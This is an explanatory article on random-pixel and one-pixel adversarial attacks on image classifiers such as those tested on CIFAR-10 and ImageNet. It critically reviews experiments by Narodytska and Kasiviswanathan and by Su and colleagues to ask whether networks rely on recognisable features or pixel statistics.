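# Random-pixel attacks on image classifiers and whether networks rely on recognisable features or pixel statistics

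## Image classifiers, features and what was known before 2016

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label such as "cat" or "truck" to a picture. A random-pixel attack makes it give a wrong label by changing a few pixels at randomly drawn positions. The attacker usually tries many such changes and keeps one that works. A person looking at an altered picture of a cat still sees the same cat with a speck or two on it, so some people take the errors as a sign that classifiers match statistical patterns in pixel values and have not learned what a cat looks like. Others answer that a long search will find failures in almost any system, or that the objects really have these patterns but people happen not to notice them. The dispute is partly about experiments and partly about what the word "feature" means.

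### From pixels to class scores

A digital colour image is a grid of pixels, each holding three whole numbers from 0 to 255 for red, green and blue. The simplest classifier multiplies every one of these numbers by a weight and adds up the results, once for each class. The score for one class is

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

where xᵢ is a pixel value, wᵢ is its weight and b is a constant. The class with the highest score supplies the label. If a single value changes by Δxᵢ, the score changes by wᵢΔxᵢ and no more, whatever the other pixels contain.

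*Image Classification* (2025), a lecture from Stanford's computer vision course CS231n, has a toy example with four grey pixels, valued 56, 231, 24 and 2. The scores are −96.8 for cat, 437.9 for dog and 60.75 for ship (the slide prints 61.95, the ship sum without its constant). The fourth pixel has a weight of 2.0 for cat and 0 for dog, so raising it from 2 to 255 adds 506 to the cat score and nothing to the dog score, but dog still wins by 28.7. No other change to one pixel comes closer to changing the label. Blackening the second pixel as well takes 300.3 from the dog score and adds 115.5 to the cat score, which changes the label to cat. These changes shrink the margin, which is the score of the true class minus the highest score of any other class.

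The softmax function turns scores into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. Scores of 3.2, 5.1 and −1.7, for example, become 0.13, 0.87 and 0.00. Training adjusts the weights in small steps so that the correct labels of the example images get higher probabilities. The procedure does not specify which regularities the weights should capture, so a network can learn to recognise cats by their whiskers or by a shade of carpet that often appears with cats in the example images.

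A neural network computes weighted sums in layers, with a simple nonlinear step between layers, such as replacing negative results with zero. In a convolutional network, long the standard design for images, the early layers slide small windows of weights across the picture and compute one weighted sum at each position. The weights in a window stay the same as it moves, so a window that responds to a diagonal edge does so anywhere in the image. Later layers process the outputs of earlier layers in the same way, so numbers deeper in the network depend on larger patches of the image.

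A pixel now falls under up to 25 positions of a 5-by-5 window, and its effect depends on its neighbours. "Weight times change" becomes an approximation that holds only for small changes, with the gradient (the rate at which a score changes as each pixel value changes) in place of the weight. A jump from black to white is a large change, and the gradient can be a poor guide to its effect.

Most of the experiments use two collections of photographs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing, in ten classes such as airplane, cat, frog and truck (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). The competition version of ImageNet has 1,281,167 training photographs in 1,000 classes, 120 of them dog breeds (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*). Researchers usually crop these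 photographs to 224 by 224 pixels, which gives 50,176 pixels compared with CIFAR-10's 1,024. One pixel is therefore a 49 times larger share of a CIFAR-10 image, where a dog's whole eye may be a single pixel. Early work also used MNIST, a set of greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels.

### What an attacker may change and know

An attack needs a limit on how much it can change an image, or the attacker could replace the image with a picture of something else. One kind of limit, called L0, restricts how many pixels may change. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) uses the usual form, in which at most k pixels may change, each to any legal value, and k is called the pixel budget. An L∞ limit instead lets every pixel change, but none by more than a small amount ε. An L0 attack leaves a few glaring specks, while an L∞ attack leaves a haze that people often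 cannot see.

Even changing a single pixel (k = 1) allows about 17 billion altered versions of a CIFAR-10 image, because there are 1,024 positions and about 16.8 million possible colours for each. Testing a classifier on one of these chosen at random is very different from testing it on the one it handles worst.

How well an attacker can search depends on their access to the network. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's weights and can compute gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit images and read the outputs. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, ranked attackers more finely, from those who have the weights and training data to those who have only past inputs and outputs and cannot submit new inputs. Trying random pixels needs no gradients, so it is a black-box attack. *Propose with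 the Gradient* treats all few-pixel attacks, with or without gradients, as local searches over which pixels to change and which values to give them.

### Three meanings of "feature"

In everyday speech a feature of a cat is something one can point to and name, such as an ear or a tail. In statistics and machine learning, a feature may be any function of the input that helps to predict the label, including the average blueness of the top rows of pixels. People who study the insides of networks often use the word for a direction in a network's activity: a particular mixture of its internal units, whose strength rises and falls from image to image. (Older papers add to the muddle by calling each single pixel value a feature.)

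Researchers have not settled on a single definition of "feature". *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), an influential study of how networks pack information into few units, offers three working definitions without committing to any: any function of the input, a property that people can understand, and a property that a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron to. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) finds that the word is applied to neurons, directions and parts of circuits, and attributes this to real disagreement about the right level of analysis.

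The claim that a network "relies on pixel distributions instead of features" means different things depending on how features are defined. If they are nameable parts, such as ears and whiskers, the claim is that a network's cat score depends on regularities of colour and texture and very little on those parts. This is a substantial claim that could be false. But features can also be defined as any functions of the pixel values that help predict the label. Pixel regularities that predict the label are then features themselves, so the only questions left are which features a network uses and how easily a small change to the image reverses them.

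A direction in a network's internal activity may appear to represent a concept but respond to something narrower. For example, a direction that is active for dogs might respond only to fur texture. A wrong label from the classifier cannot reveal this, so researchers have to examine the internal activity and intervene on it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of such methods, sets the standard that if a direction really corresponds to a concept, strengthening or suppressing it should change the behaviour tied to that concept.

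Finding a theme in a direction (a mixture of units) is weak evidence that the network uses that direction as a feature. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) collected the photographs that most strongly activated single units of AlexNet, the convolutional network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition, and found themes such as white flowers. They found equally coherent themes, such as dogs with brown heads, for random mixtures of units.

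For clarity, "feature" here has its broad statistical sense, and "recognisable feature" means a part or property that people can name. "Surface statistics" means regularities in pixel values that predict the label in a dataset without depending on any recognisable part.

### Adversarial examples, 2013 to 2015

The same paper by Szegedy and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial example" for an image deliberately altered slightly so that a network misclassifies it. They used the network's gradients to search for the smallest change r that gives the image x + r a chosen wrong label while keeping all pixel values valid. For every network and image they tried, they found a change that was hard to see. In one set of varied photographs, AlexNet labelled every altered image "ostrich".

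Their comparison with random noise is the most relevant to random-pixel attacks. For one small digit network, adversarial changes with an average size of 0.062 (on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1) caused errors on 100% of the test images. Random noise of about the same size caused errors on 2.2%, barely above the 2% that the network got wrong on unchanged images. Even when the noise was so heavy that people could hardly read the digits, the network still classified about half of them correctly. The adversarial changes caused errors because of their direction, which random noise almost never matches.

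The changes also carried over between networks. When enlarged to a size of 0.1, the changes made for that network fooled a differently built one, trained on the same images, 98% of the time. They fooled a third network, trained on a completely separate set of images, 43% of the time, compared with under 3% for random noise of the same size. Accidents in the training of a single network cannot explain these results. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets that are too rare to appear in a test set but are close to almost every image, much as the rational numbers lie among the reals. They said they did not deeply understand how often such pockets occur.

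Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, rejected the pockets explanation and offered a simpler one based on a linear score. Such a score is w·x, where x is the image, w is the list of weights, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and summing. Adding a change η to the image makes the score w·x + w·η. If every entry of η has size ε and the same sign as its weight, every entry raises the score. With n pixel values and weights of average size m, the total increase is εmn. This increase grows with the number of pixels even though no pixel changes by more than ε, so changes too small to see can add up to a large change in the score.

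Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks, built mostly from linear pieces, behave much like linear models. Their attack changes each pixel by ε in a single step, in the direction given by the sign of the gradient. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, it raised one network's error rate to 89.4%. Including these altered images in training, a method now called adversarial training, cut that figure to 17.9% for the same kind of network. Training with random noise of the same size left it at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the noise. They also used linearity to explain why different networks share errors, arguing that networks trained on the same task end up with similar weights.

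Very little of this carries over to changing a few pixels, because there are so few changes to add up. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. Moving each by one step out of 255 shifts a linear score by up to about 12m, where m is the average size of a weight. Changing one pixel of average weight from one extreme to the other in all three colours shifts the score by 3m at most. On a 224-by-224 image, the comparison is roughly 590m against 3m. If changing a few pixels flips a label, then either the original label won by a small margin, the network is far more sensitive to those pixels than to average ones, or its nonlinear steps amplify the change.

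Goodfellow and colleagues also concluded that classifiers that do excellently on test images are "not learning the true underlying concepts that determine the correct output label", a conclusion later readers attached to pixel attacks. The group compared these classifiers to a Potemkin village, an impressive facade that works on natural images but is exposed as a fake on unusual ones.

Their evidence supports a narrower claim, that the classifiers' scores do not track people's concepts everywhere around a natural image. It does not show that recognisable features play no part, because the accumulation argument applies to any nearly linear score in many dimensions, including one whose weights trace the outline of an ear. The same paper contains better evidence for the sceptics. A linear classifier that separated 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate had a 99% error rate once every pixel had moved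 along the sign of its weight, and people could see no clear connection between that pattern of signs and 3s or 7s.

The last relevant work from before 2016 was a few-pixel attack by Papernot and colleagues, though it was white-box. It used the network's gradients to rank pairs of pixels by how much they would raise the score of a chosen wrong digit and lower the scores of the rest, set the best pair to full intensity, and repeated. The attack produced the chosen digit in 97.10% of attempts, changing on average 32 of the 784 pixels. People recruited online read 95.3% of unaltered digits correctly, and about 90% of altered ones when no more than a seventh of the pixels had changed. When the attack started from a blank image with 0, 2, 3 or 5 as the target, the pixels it picked formed a legible version of that digit, so at least on simple digits, the pixels that most affected the network's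 output could form a shape that people recognise.

### The question as a test

If a network recognises cats by their ears, whiskers and outline, changing a few pixels in a photograph of ordinary size should not change the label, because each of these features covers many pixels and nearly all the evidence remains. The exceptions should be images where the cat score is only slightly higher than the score for another label, or images so small that a single pixel covers a whole eye. The pixels that matter should lie on the animal, and the wrong labels should be similar categories such as dog.

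If a network relies on surface statistics, the expected effect of changing one pixel depends on the statistic. Fully changing one pixel in a CIFAR-10 image moves the average brightness by at most a quarter of one step on the 0–255 scale, so a network that relied on average colour would be as stable as one that relied on recognisable features such as ears. A network that relied on fine contrast could be more sensitive, because an isolated bright pixel creates a sharp local contrast that small windows of weights can respond to strongly, whether it falls on the object or the background.

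A high success rate after thousands of tries does not show whether a network relies on recognisable features or on fine-grained pixel statistics, because the search may have found a rare weak spot in a network that uses features. Changing a few random pixels once in each image and counting every result is a more informative test. If the network relies on recognisable features, these changes should almost never alter a label that had a wide margin, whereas if it relies on pixel statistics, they should alter labels often, almost regardless of where the pixels are.

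## Changing one or fifty randomly chosen pixels (2016)

In December 2016, Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan of Samsung Research America published an experiment close to this test in *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks*. They asked whether changing one pixel can make a network err and how strong the change must be. They drew pixels at random and counted both the changes that worked and those that did nothing. With their strongest setting, almost 80% of the pixels they drew in CIFAR-10 images flipped the label. That setting used brightness values that no photograph can contain, so they also built a second attack, which keeps brightness values within the valid range but has to search for the right pixels.

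### How RandAdv counts critical pixels

The first attack, RandAdv, works on normalised images. Before a picture enters a network, a program usually subtracts an average from every colour value and rescales the result, which turns the range from 0 to 255 into a narrow range around zero. Dark values become negative and bright values positive. RandAdv starts with an image that the network labels correctly, a strength p and a number of tries U, and then runs a short loop:

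1. Draw one pixel position at random.
2. Replace each of the pixel's three colour values with p times its sign, so that positive values become p and negative values become −p.
3. Submit the altered image to the network and read the label.
4. If the label is wrong, count the pixel as critical.
5. Undo the change and return to step 1, stopping after U draws.

The output is the number of critical draws divided by U. At p = 10, for example, a pixel with the normalised values 0.4, −0.3 and 1.1 becomes 10, −10 and 10, and all other pixels stay the same. The attacker needs only the network's label.

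Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan call a pixel critical if changing it alone, to some colour, can make the network misclassify the image. RandAdv tries only one new colour at each position, so its percentages apply only to that colour at that strength. A pixel that has no effect in the test might still cause a misclassification if changed to another colour.

Averaged over many images, the output is the chance that a single random change, made without any search, flips a correct label. The experiment also gives the share of images in which at least one of the U draws worked, which tends to rise as U increases.

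The experiment used 1,000 random test images from each of four datasets: CIFAR-10, MNIST, SVHN (digits from photographs of house numbers) and STL10 (photographs of objects, 96 by 96 pixels). It attacked two convolutional designs, Network-in-Network and VGG, and the counts exclude images that a network already got wrong. The strength p was 1, 5, 10 or 100. U was half the number of pixels in the image, which gives 392 tries for MNIST, 512 for CIFAR-10 and 4,608 for STL10. Positions can repeat, so 512 tries reach only about 403 of a CIFAR-10 image's 1,024 pixels.

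### More critical pixels on small, busy images

The figure of almost 80% is for CIFAR-10 at p = 100. Both the fraction of critical pixels and the share of images with at least one critical pixel grew with p, but even p = 1 was sometimes enough. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan show an automobile that was misclassified as a truck and a cat that was misclassified as a dog after one such change. The wrong labels are similar to the right ones, as one would expect if the network used recognisable features and already favoured the right label only slightly, but two hand-picked images cannot establish a pattern.

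RandAdv found fewer critical pixels on MNIST and STL10. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan suggest that this is because most pixels of an MNIST image are blank background, where a change matters less, and because one pixel matters less in the larger STL10 images. *AESOP* (2023) supports the explanation for MNIST. It tried all 256 grey levels at every position in the 10,000 MNIST test images. The two outermost rings of pixels make up 26.5% of the picture but held only 3.9% of the successful changes. On images of the digit 1, many of the successful changes formed a vertical band in the shape of the digit. The location of a changed pixel therefore matters on MNIST, which one would not expect if a sharp speck anywhere could change the network's classification.

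Because a single pixel is such a small part of an ImageNet photograph, Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan changed 50 at once, again at random positions. That is about 0.1% of a 224-by-224 image. They call a set of pixels critical if changing it flips the label, and they tried up to 5,000 random sets per image. There are more than 10¹⁷⁰ possible sets of 50, too many to check, but a random sample still gives a fair estimate of the fraction that are critical. As on the smaller images, a larger p produced more critical sets and made them easier to find.

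### Values that no photograph can contain

Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan themselves raise the main objection to the 80% figure. They call it a shortcoming of their method that a large p puts the pixel's value outside the range of real images.

A calculation with a linear score illustrates how much this matters. Suppose normalised values run from −2 to 2, the true class leads by a margin of 3, and one colour value has a weight of 0.05 against the true class. The largest legal change, from −2 to 2, cuts the margin by 0.05 × 4 = 0.2 and leaves a lead of 2.8. Replacing a value of 1 with 100 cuts the margin by 0.05 × 99 = 4.95, and the label flips. Flipping it with a legal change would require a weight of 0.75, 15 times as large. RandAdv cannot use the whole legal range because it preserves the sign of each value. Of the four strengths in the experiment, only p = 1 produces a legal image on this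 scale.

A network that recognised cats by their ears would fail in the same way. One of its windows might respond to the edge of an ear, and a pixel value 50 times the legal maximum would produce a far stronger response than any real ear could. A standard convolutional network has no cap on that response. Trencseni (2019), in *MNIST pixel attacks with Pytorch*, a small replication on a blog, attributes the problem to the step that replaces negative numbers with zero but leaves high values unchanged. In that replication, setting 20 random pixels to five times the legal maximum cut a network's accuracy from 98.9% to about 50%.

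The comparison with human vision also fails for these values. A screen cannot display a value of 100 on a scale that ends at 2, so a person would see an ordinary bright pixel while the network received the full 100. Limiting every value to the legal range before the image enters the network would reduce each change to an ordinary one.

How far the objection applies to ImageNet depends on the scale of the pixel values. The ImageNet networks were pre-trained and had their own normalisation procedures. If a procedure subtracts the average colour without rescaling, values run from roughly −120 to 150, and 100 is an ordinary brightness.

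Later experiments with legal colours found far fewer critical pixels. *Foolbox* (Rauber, Brendel and Bethge, 2017), a collection of attack programs, includes a version of the single-pixel test that sets a pixel to black or white and tries every position in turn. Trencseni tried a white pixel at all 784 positions in MNIST images and changed the classification of 69 out of 10,000. The exhaustive search in *AESOP* found a successful one-pixel change for about 2% of images (2.16% for one network, whose ordinary error rate was 0.22%). These are the shares of images for which at least one of hundreds or thousands of changes worked, so the chance that a single random change works must be lower.

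The closest CIFAR-10 counterpart using legal pixel values is in *Understanding the One-pixel Attack* (Vargas and Su, 2019). Vargas and Su searched for a one-pixel change that flipped an image's label, then applied the same change once at a random position in the same image. The moved change flipped the label in 3.1% of cases for ResNet, a very deep network, and 4.9% for LeNet, a much smaller one. These percentages cover only the images for which the search had succeeded, which were 1,638 of 5,000 for ResNet and 2,934 for LeNet. If the other images never flip, the rates over all 5,000 are about 1.0% and 2.9%. The comparison with the 2016 experiment is rough because the networks and colours differ, but those differences can't explain such a large drop from 80%. Most of the 80% reflects how networks respond to impossible inputs, so it is weak evidence of how they recognise ordinary images.

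### How repeated tries turn a small chance into a high success rate

Even with legal colours, the share of images that an attack breaks can be close to 100% while almost every individual change is harmless. Suppose that a fraction c of an image's pixels are critical. One draw misses them with probability 1 − c, and U independent draws all miss with probability (1 − c)ᵁ. The chance of at least one hit is therefore

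1 − (1 − c)ᵁ.

With c = 1%, a single random change fails 99% of the time, but the 512 draws that RandAdv makes on a CIFAR-10 image have a 99.4% chance of including at least one that causes a misclassification.

The number of tries also distorts comparisons between datasets. If 0.1% of pixels are critical, which is about one pixel in a CIFAR-10 image, 512 draws have a 40% chance of hitting one. With the same fraction of critical pixels, the 4,608 draws on an STL10 image have a 99% chance. Attacks on two networks that are equally sensitive to a random pixel could therefore have very different success rates, only because the attacker makes more draws on larger images.

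The formula applies to one image at a time, and very different patterns across images can produce the same average. An average of 1% could mean that 1% of the pixels are critical in every image. This would point to a weakness across the whole dataset, and 512 draws would break nearly all the images. The same average could also mean that every pixel is critical in one image out of a hundred and none is critical in the rest. This would point to a few images with very small margins, and the success rate would stay at 1% however many draws the attacker made. RandAdv's two measures together can distinguish these cases, which a success rate alone cannot do.

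### LocSearchAdv, a search that stays in range

To avoid illegal images, Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan built a second attack, LocSearchAdv, that changes more pixels but chooses them carefully. RandAdv needs only the network's top label, while LocSearchAdv also needs the probability of the true class.

The attack begins with a random tenth of the image's pixels as candidates, about 102 on CIFAR-10. It sets each candidate separately to an extreme value, as RandAdv does, and measures how far the probability of the true class falls. These test copies are used only to rank the pixels, so their values may be outside the valid range. An online service that accepts only ordinary image files would therefore not allow this version of the attack. The five pixels with the largest effect then receive a smaller change in the working image, one that stays within the valid range. If the label is now wrong,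 the attack stops. Otherwise the next candidates are the pixels within five rows and columns of those five, and the process repeats for up to 150 rounds. A pixel that has just changed is excluded from the next 30 rounds. The published pseudocode sorts the candidates with the least useful first, but it is clear from the accompanying explanation that the most useful should come first.

The legal change multiplies each colour value by 1.5. If the result falls outside the range, the attack adds or subtracts the width of the range to bring it back inside. On a scale from −2 to 2, a value of 1 becomes 1.5, but 1.6 becomes 2.4 and wraps around to −1.6, which turns a bright pixel dark.

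On CIFAR-10, this attack raised the error rate above 97% for all four networks tested, changing an average of 3% to 4% of the pixels. The error rates include images that the networks misclassified before any attack, and the harder datasets had many such images. The fifth column of the table excludes them, assuming that the networks still misclassified them after the attack.

| Images | Network | Error before | Error after | Correct labels flipped | Average pixels changed |
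|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Network-in-Network | 0.3% | 91.4% | 91% | 18 of 784 |
| CIFAR-10 | Network-in-Network | 11.7% | 97.6% | 97% | 38 of 1,024 |
| STL10 | Network-in-Network | 29.8% | 58.2% | 40% | 111 of 9,216 |
| ImageNet | VGG CNN-S | 58.3% | 93.6% | 85% | 216 of 50,176 |
| ImageNet | 19-layer VGG | 46.4% | 72.1% | 48% | 276 of 50,176 |

The attack needed to change about 0.5% of the pixels in an ImageNet image, or more than 200, and it failed on about half of the images that the 19-layer network had labelled correctly. On STL10 it failed on most correctly labelled images, even though it could change up to 750 pixels. Neither image size nor accuracy alone explains the pattern. ImageNet photographs are larger than STL10's, yet the attack succeeded on them more often. The 19-layer network was the most accurate of the four tested on ImageNet and the hardest to fool, but on STL10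 the less accurate networks were harder to fool.

Many of the errors were narrow. On ImageNet, the winning wrong label had an average probability of about 0.3, partly because the attack stops at the first error and partly because 1,000 classes share the total. The CIFAR-10 results are harder to dismiss as near misses. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan continued the attack until the network ranked the true class fifth or lower out of ten. This succeeded on about 59% of the images where the true class had initially been in the top four, and required changing 7.3% of the pixels, or about 74.

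Thirty-eight pixels is also far more than a legal attack needs. In *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2019) tried changing each pixel to each of the eight most extreme legal colours, then combined the most damaging changes. They needed an average of 2.75 pixels on CIFAR-10, so LocSearchAdv gives only an upper limit on how many pixels it takes to flip a label.

Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan compared their attack, LocSearchAdv, with the one-step gradient method of Goodfellow and colleagues. On one CIFAR-10 network, the gradient method raised the error rate to 70.7%, against 97.6% for LocSearchAdv. On a VGG network with batch normalisation, a step that rescales a network's internal values, the gradient method produced no new errors, while LocSearchAdv reached 97.5%. The network was therefore not robust, but the single gradient step did not reveal its weaknesses.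 However, the gradient method outperformed LocSearchAdv on the 19-layer ImageNet network and on the STL10 networks without batch normalisation.

Between 25% and 43% of the altered CIFAR-10 images also fooled variants of the network with different filter sizes, numbers of layers or learning rates. Networks therefore share some of these weaknesses, as Szegedy and colleagues had found for changes to the whole image.

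### Which pixels the search chose

Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan compared the pixels that LocSearchAdv chose on ImageNet with a saliency map, which ranks pixels by how steeply the probability of the true class changes with each one. The top tenth of the map contained more than 23% of the chosen pixels, compared with 10% for pixels picked at random, so the search found some of the pixels that the gradient would have identified, without access to the gradient. They did not test whether the pixels that matter lie on the object.

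They calculated that such an overlap was very unlikely to occur by chance for about 200 pixels. The calculation treats the pixels as independent, but the search looks for new pixels next to old ones and salient pixels tend to cluster, so the result is less certain than the calculation implies. The overlap is also modest, since up to 77% of the chosen pixels lay outside the top tenth. A saliency map shows what influences the score, whether or not it is part of the object. If a network identified birds by the blue of the sky, the map would highlight the sky.

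In *Revealing vulnerable regions through diverse adversarial examples*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) used a guided search to find many critical pixels per image on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They reason that critical pixels in the background would suggest that a network relies too much on irrelevant details. This is plausible but does not necessarily follow, since a network can react to a bright speck on a plain wall without having used the wall to recognise the object.

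The wrong labels on ImageNet are similarly mixed. In the examples that Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan show, a jay was labelled a junco and an ostrich a goose, both confusions between birds, and a stingray was labelled a sea lion. But an artichoke was also labelled a sleeping bag, and a hare a cheetah. Individual examples can support either reading, and the experiment did not count how often the wrong label was a similar category.

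Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan's 2017 workshop version, *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, leaves out RandAdv, critical pixels and the saliency comparison. It keeps the LocSearchAdv results and adds attacks that aim for a particular wrong label. On CIFAR-10, these attacks got 71.6% of the images from other classes labelled "bird" but only 20.9% labelled "frog". Changing a few dozen pixels was evidently not enough to produce any chosen label reliably.

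Both versions report that adversarial training on images altered by LocSearchAdv made networks only 1% to 2% better, on average, at resisting new attacks of the same kind. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan attribute this small gain to the altered images being unlike the original data. That cannot be the whole explanation, because adversarial training helped a great deal in the work of Goodfellow and colleagues, whose altered images were also unlike the original data. Croce and Hein found that adversarial training on changes spread across the whole image, with a limit on their total size, did make few-pixel attacks somewhat less effective.

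## The one-pixel attack and its comparison with random search (2017 to 2019)

An attacker who may change only one pixel, and only to a legal colour, has to search for the rare changes that work. In *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) searched with a method that imitates natural selection, and changed the classifier's label for roughly two thirds of their small test images. They also ran a plain random search for comparison, with success rates between 16% and 50%. These rates are more useful than the two-thirds figure for judging how common such pixels are.

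The three worked at Kyushu University in Japan. They revised the paper several times, changing some figures, before a journal published it in 2019. They credit Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan with the only earlier mention of one-pixel changes but write that the pair never measured them systematically. That is accurate for the 2017 workshop paper they cite, but the 2016 version contains the RandAdv counts.

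### How the attack breeds candidates

Each candidate is a list of five numbers: the column and row of a pixel, and its new red, green and blue values. The search method, differential evolution, improves a whole population of candidates at once:

1. Draw 400 candidates at random.
2. Build one child for each of them by combining three randomly chosen candidates.
3. Submit the altered images to the network and compare each child with the parent that has the same place in the list. Keep whichever gives the chosen wrong class the higher probability.
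4. Return to step 2, for up to 100 rounds, and stop early if the wrong class passes 90%.

The rule for building a child is

xᵢ(g + 1) = xᵣ₁(g) + F · (xᵣ₂(g) − xᵣ₃(g))

where g is the number of the round, r1, r2 and r3 are three different random places in the list, and F is 0.5. In words, the child is one existing candidate moved by half the difference between two others. Suppose the first candidate puts the colour (200, 40, 30) at column 10, row 12, the second puts (250, 20, 30) at column 14, row 12, and the third puts (150, 60, 90) at column 10, row 8. Half the difference between the second and the third is 2 columns, 2 rows and a colour shift of (50, −20, −30). The child therefore puts (250, 20, 0) at column 12, row 14.

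While the candidates are scattered across the image, these differences are large and the children land far away. Once the survivors gather around a promising pixel, the steps shrink and the search settles on the exact position and colour. (In an earlier version, Su and colleagues printed a plus sign inside the bracket. That would double the numbers, on average, in every round.)

The attack uses no gradients but, unlike RandAdv, it needs the network's probabilities. Su and colleagues attacked three convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, using 500 images for each. They ran nine searches per image, one for each wrong class, and counted the attack on that image as successful if any of the nine succeeded. Producing an altered image took 12,400 to 20,000 evaluations on average, depending on the network. The changes were large, averaging 123 to 145 steps out of 255 in each colour channel.

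| Network | Ordinary accuracy | Random search, Kaggle images | Evolution, Kaggle images | Evolution, original CIFAR-10 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-convolutional | 85.6% | 49.70% | 68.71% | 22.60% |
| Network-in-Network | 87.2% | 41.72% | 71.66% | 35.20% |
| VGG16 | 83.3% | 15.57% | 63.53% | 31.40% |

Earlier versions give 72.85% in place of 71.66%.

### A random search with an unclear budget

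As a control, Su and colleagues changed one random pixel to a random colour, checked the network's label, then tried again from the original image. This random search fooled the all-convolutional network on nearly three quarters as many images as the evolutionary search did, but fooled VGG16 on only about a quarter as many.

How to interpret these figures depends on the number of tries, and the paper gives two numbers. It describes 100 tries per image, then states that both methods used 80,000 evaluations. (A full run of evolution has 100 rounds of 400 children, or 40,000 evaluations. Counting the 400 parents again in each round would give 80,000.) If 100 tries have an even chance of breaking an image, about one random change in 145 works on it, compared with about one in 115,000 if it takes 80,000 tries to reach an even chance.

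Su and colleagues conclude that pixels able to change the label are "quite common" in the first two networks. This follows if the random search made 100 tries, but not if it made 80,000. That many tries would amount to 78 colours for every pixel in the image, so a success would show only that a critical pixel exists somewhere. The results also fit 100 tries better, because a search with 78 colours per pixel is nearly exhaustive and should have found far more than a quarter of what the evolutionary search found on VGG16.

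If the control used 100 tries per image, its success rates imply that a single random change flipped the label at least 0.5% of the time on the all-convolutional network and at least 0.16% of the time on VGG16, averaged over the images. This follows because a hundred tries are at most a hundred times as likely to succeed as one. The true averages could be much higher, because some images might flip at almost any change, and the paper does not give the number of successful tries per image.

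The comparison was uneven, though, because the random search had only 100 tries. The evolutionary search starts from 400 random candidates, so its starting set alone amounts to a random search four times as long. Some of its lead probably comes from those extra tries. To measure what the breeding adds, the random search would need as many tries as the evolutionary search, on the same images.

Running nine searches per image seems to have given evolution little further advantage. On the original CIFAR-10 images, Su and colleagues also tried a single search per image for any wrong label. It succeeded on 22.60%, 35.20% and 31.40% of images for the three networks, compared with 22.67%, 32.00% and 30.33% for the nine searches combined.

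### Junk images in the test set

The much higher rates in the Kaggle columns come from an unusual set of images. Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions, ran one on CIFAR-10 with 300,000 test images, thirty times as many as the original test set. According to *CIFAR 10*, a description accompanying a copy of the competition files, only 10,000 of them counted towards the score, and the other 290,000 were junk images added to discourage cheating.

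Su and colleagues found duplicates in the set, as well as rotated, clipped and blurred images and images with a few random bad pixels added. They note that the procedure behind these alterations is not public. They present the set as a more practical test because real images contain unknown noise. But if they drew their 500 images at random with equal probability from all 300,000, only about 17 were scored test images.

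This weakens the result in two ways. An image that already has three bad pixels differs from a clean photograph by four after the attack, so "one pixel" understates the damage. The starting label was also the network's own prediction, whether or not it was correct. If a network mistook a blurred cat for a dog and the attack changed the answer to "cat", the correction counted as a successful attack.

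In a February 2018 version, Su and colleagues described the same success rates as results on the "CIFAR-10 test dataset" and did not mention Kaggle or altered images. A reader of that version would have assumed that one pixel could change the label of most ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs.

Success rates fell by half or more in the later experiment, which used only original images that the networks classified correctly. Su and colleagues suggest that the networks were more accurate and more confident on these cleaner images. They had also retrained the networks and slightly changed the design of two of them, so the drop has more than one possible cause. VGG16 was the hardest of the three networks to fool on the Kaggle images, but the all-convolutional network was harder to fool than VGG16 on the original ones. In a caption to a table of these results, Su and colleagues conclude that one pixel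 is enough for "most of the natural images", although the two one-pixel success rates in the table are 35.20% and 31.40%.

They ran the random control only on the Kaggle images, so there is no figure for how much of the 22% to 35% a random search would have found. The ratios from those altered images can't safely be used to estimate it.

An independent reimplementation on GitHub, *one pixel attack keras*, supports the lower range. In tests on 100 samples per network, the attack succeeded 34% of the time against Network-in-Network, close to the original 35.20%. Among the other networks, the success rate ranged from 13% for a plain convolutional network to 63% for LeNet, which had an accuracy of only 74.9%. More accurate networks were not reliably more resistant, since the attack succeeded more often against DenseNet (31%), which was 94.7% accurate, than against the plain network, which was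 88.8% accurate.

Allowing three pixels instead of one raised the attack's success rate on the plain network from 13% to 58%, so the network was not broadly stable even though it usually resisted one-pixel changes. Going from three pixels to five made little difference, and for DenseNet the success rate fell from 71% to 69%. An attacker with five pixels can do anything that an attacker with three can, so the fall must come either from the search, which has to choose 25 numbers instead of 15, or from chance, if the samples differed. All of these success rates are lower limits on what an attacker could achieve.

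### One pixel in a larger photograph

On ImageNet, Su and colleagues attacked a version of AlexNet that classified 57.3% of ordinary test photographs correctly. They resized each picture to 227 by 227 pixels and searched for a change that lowered the probability of the true class. The attack changed the label of 16.04% of 105 images, or about 17 images. An earlier version of the paper gives the number of images as 150. With a sample of 105, the true rate could plausibly be from 10% to 24%.

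One pixel is about 0.002% of such a picture, so even a 16% success rate is higher than expected if the network relied on large, recognisable parts, unless the original label had a very narrow lead. The search was also too small to try every position even once, because it had the same budget as on CIFAR-10, at most about 40,000 evaluations, and the picture has 51,529 pixels.

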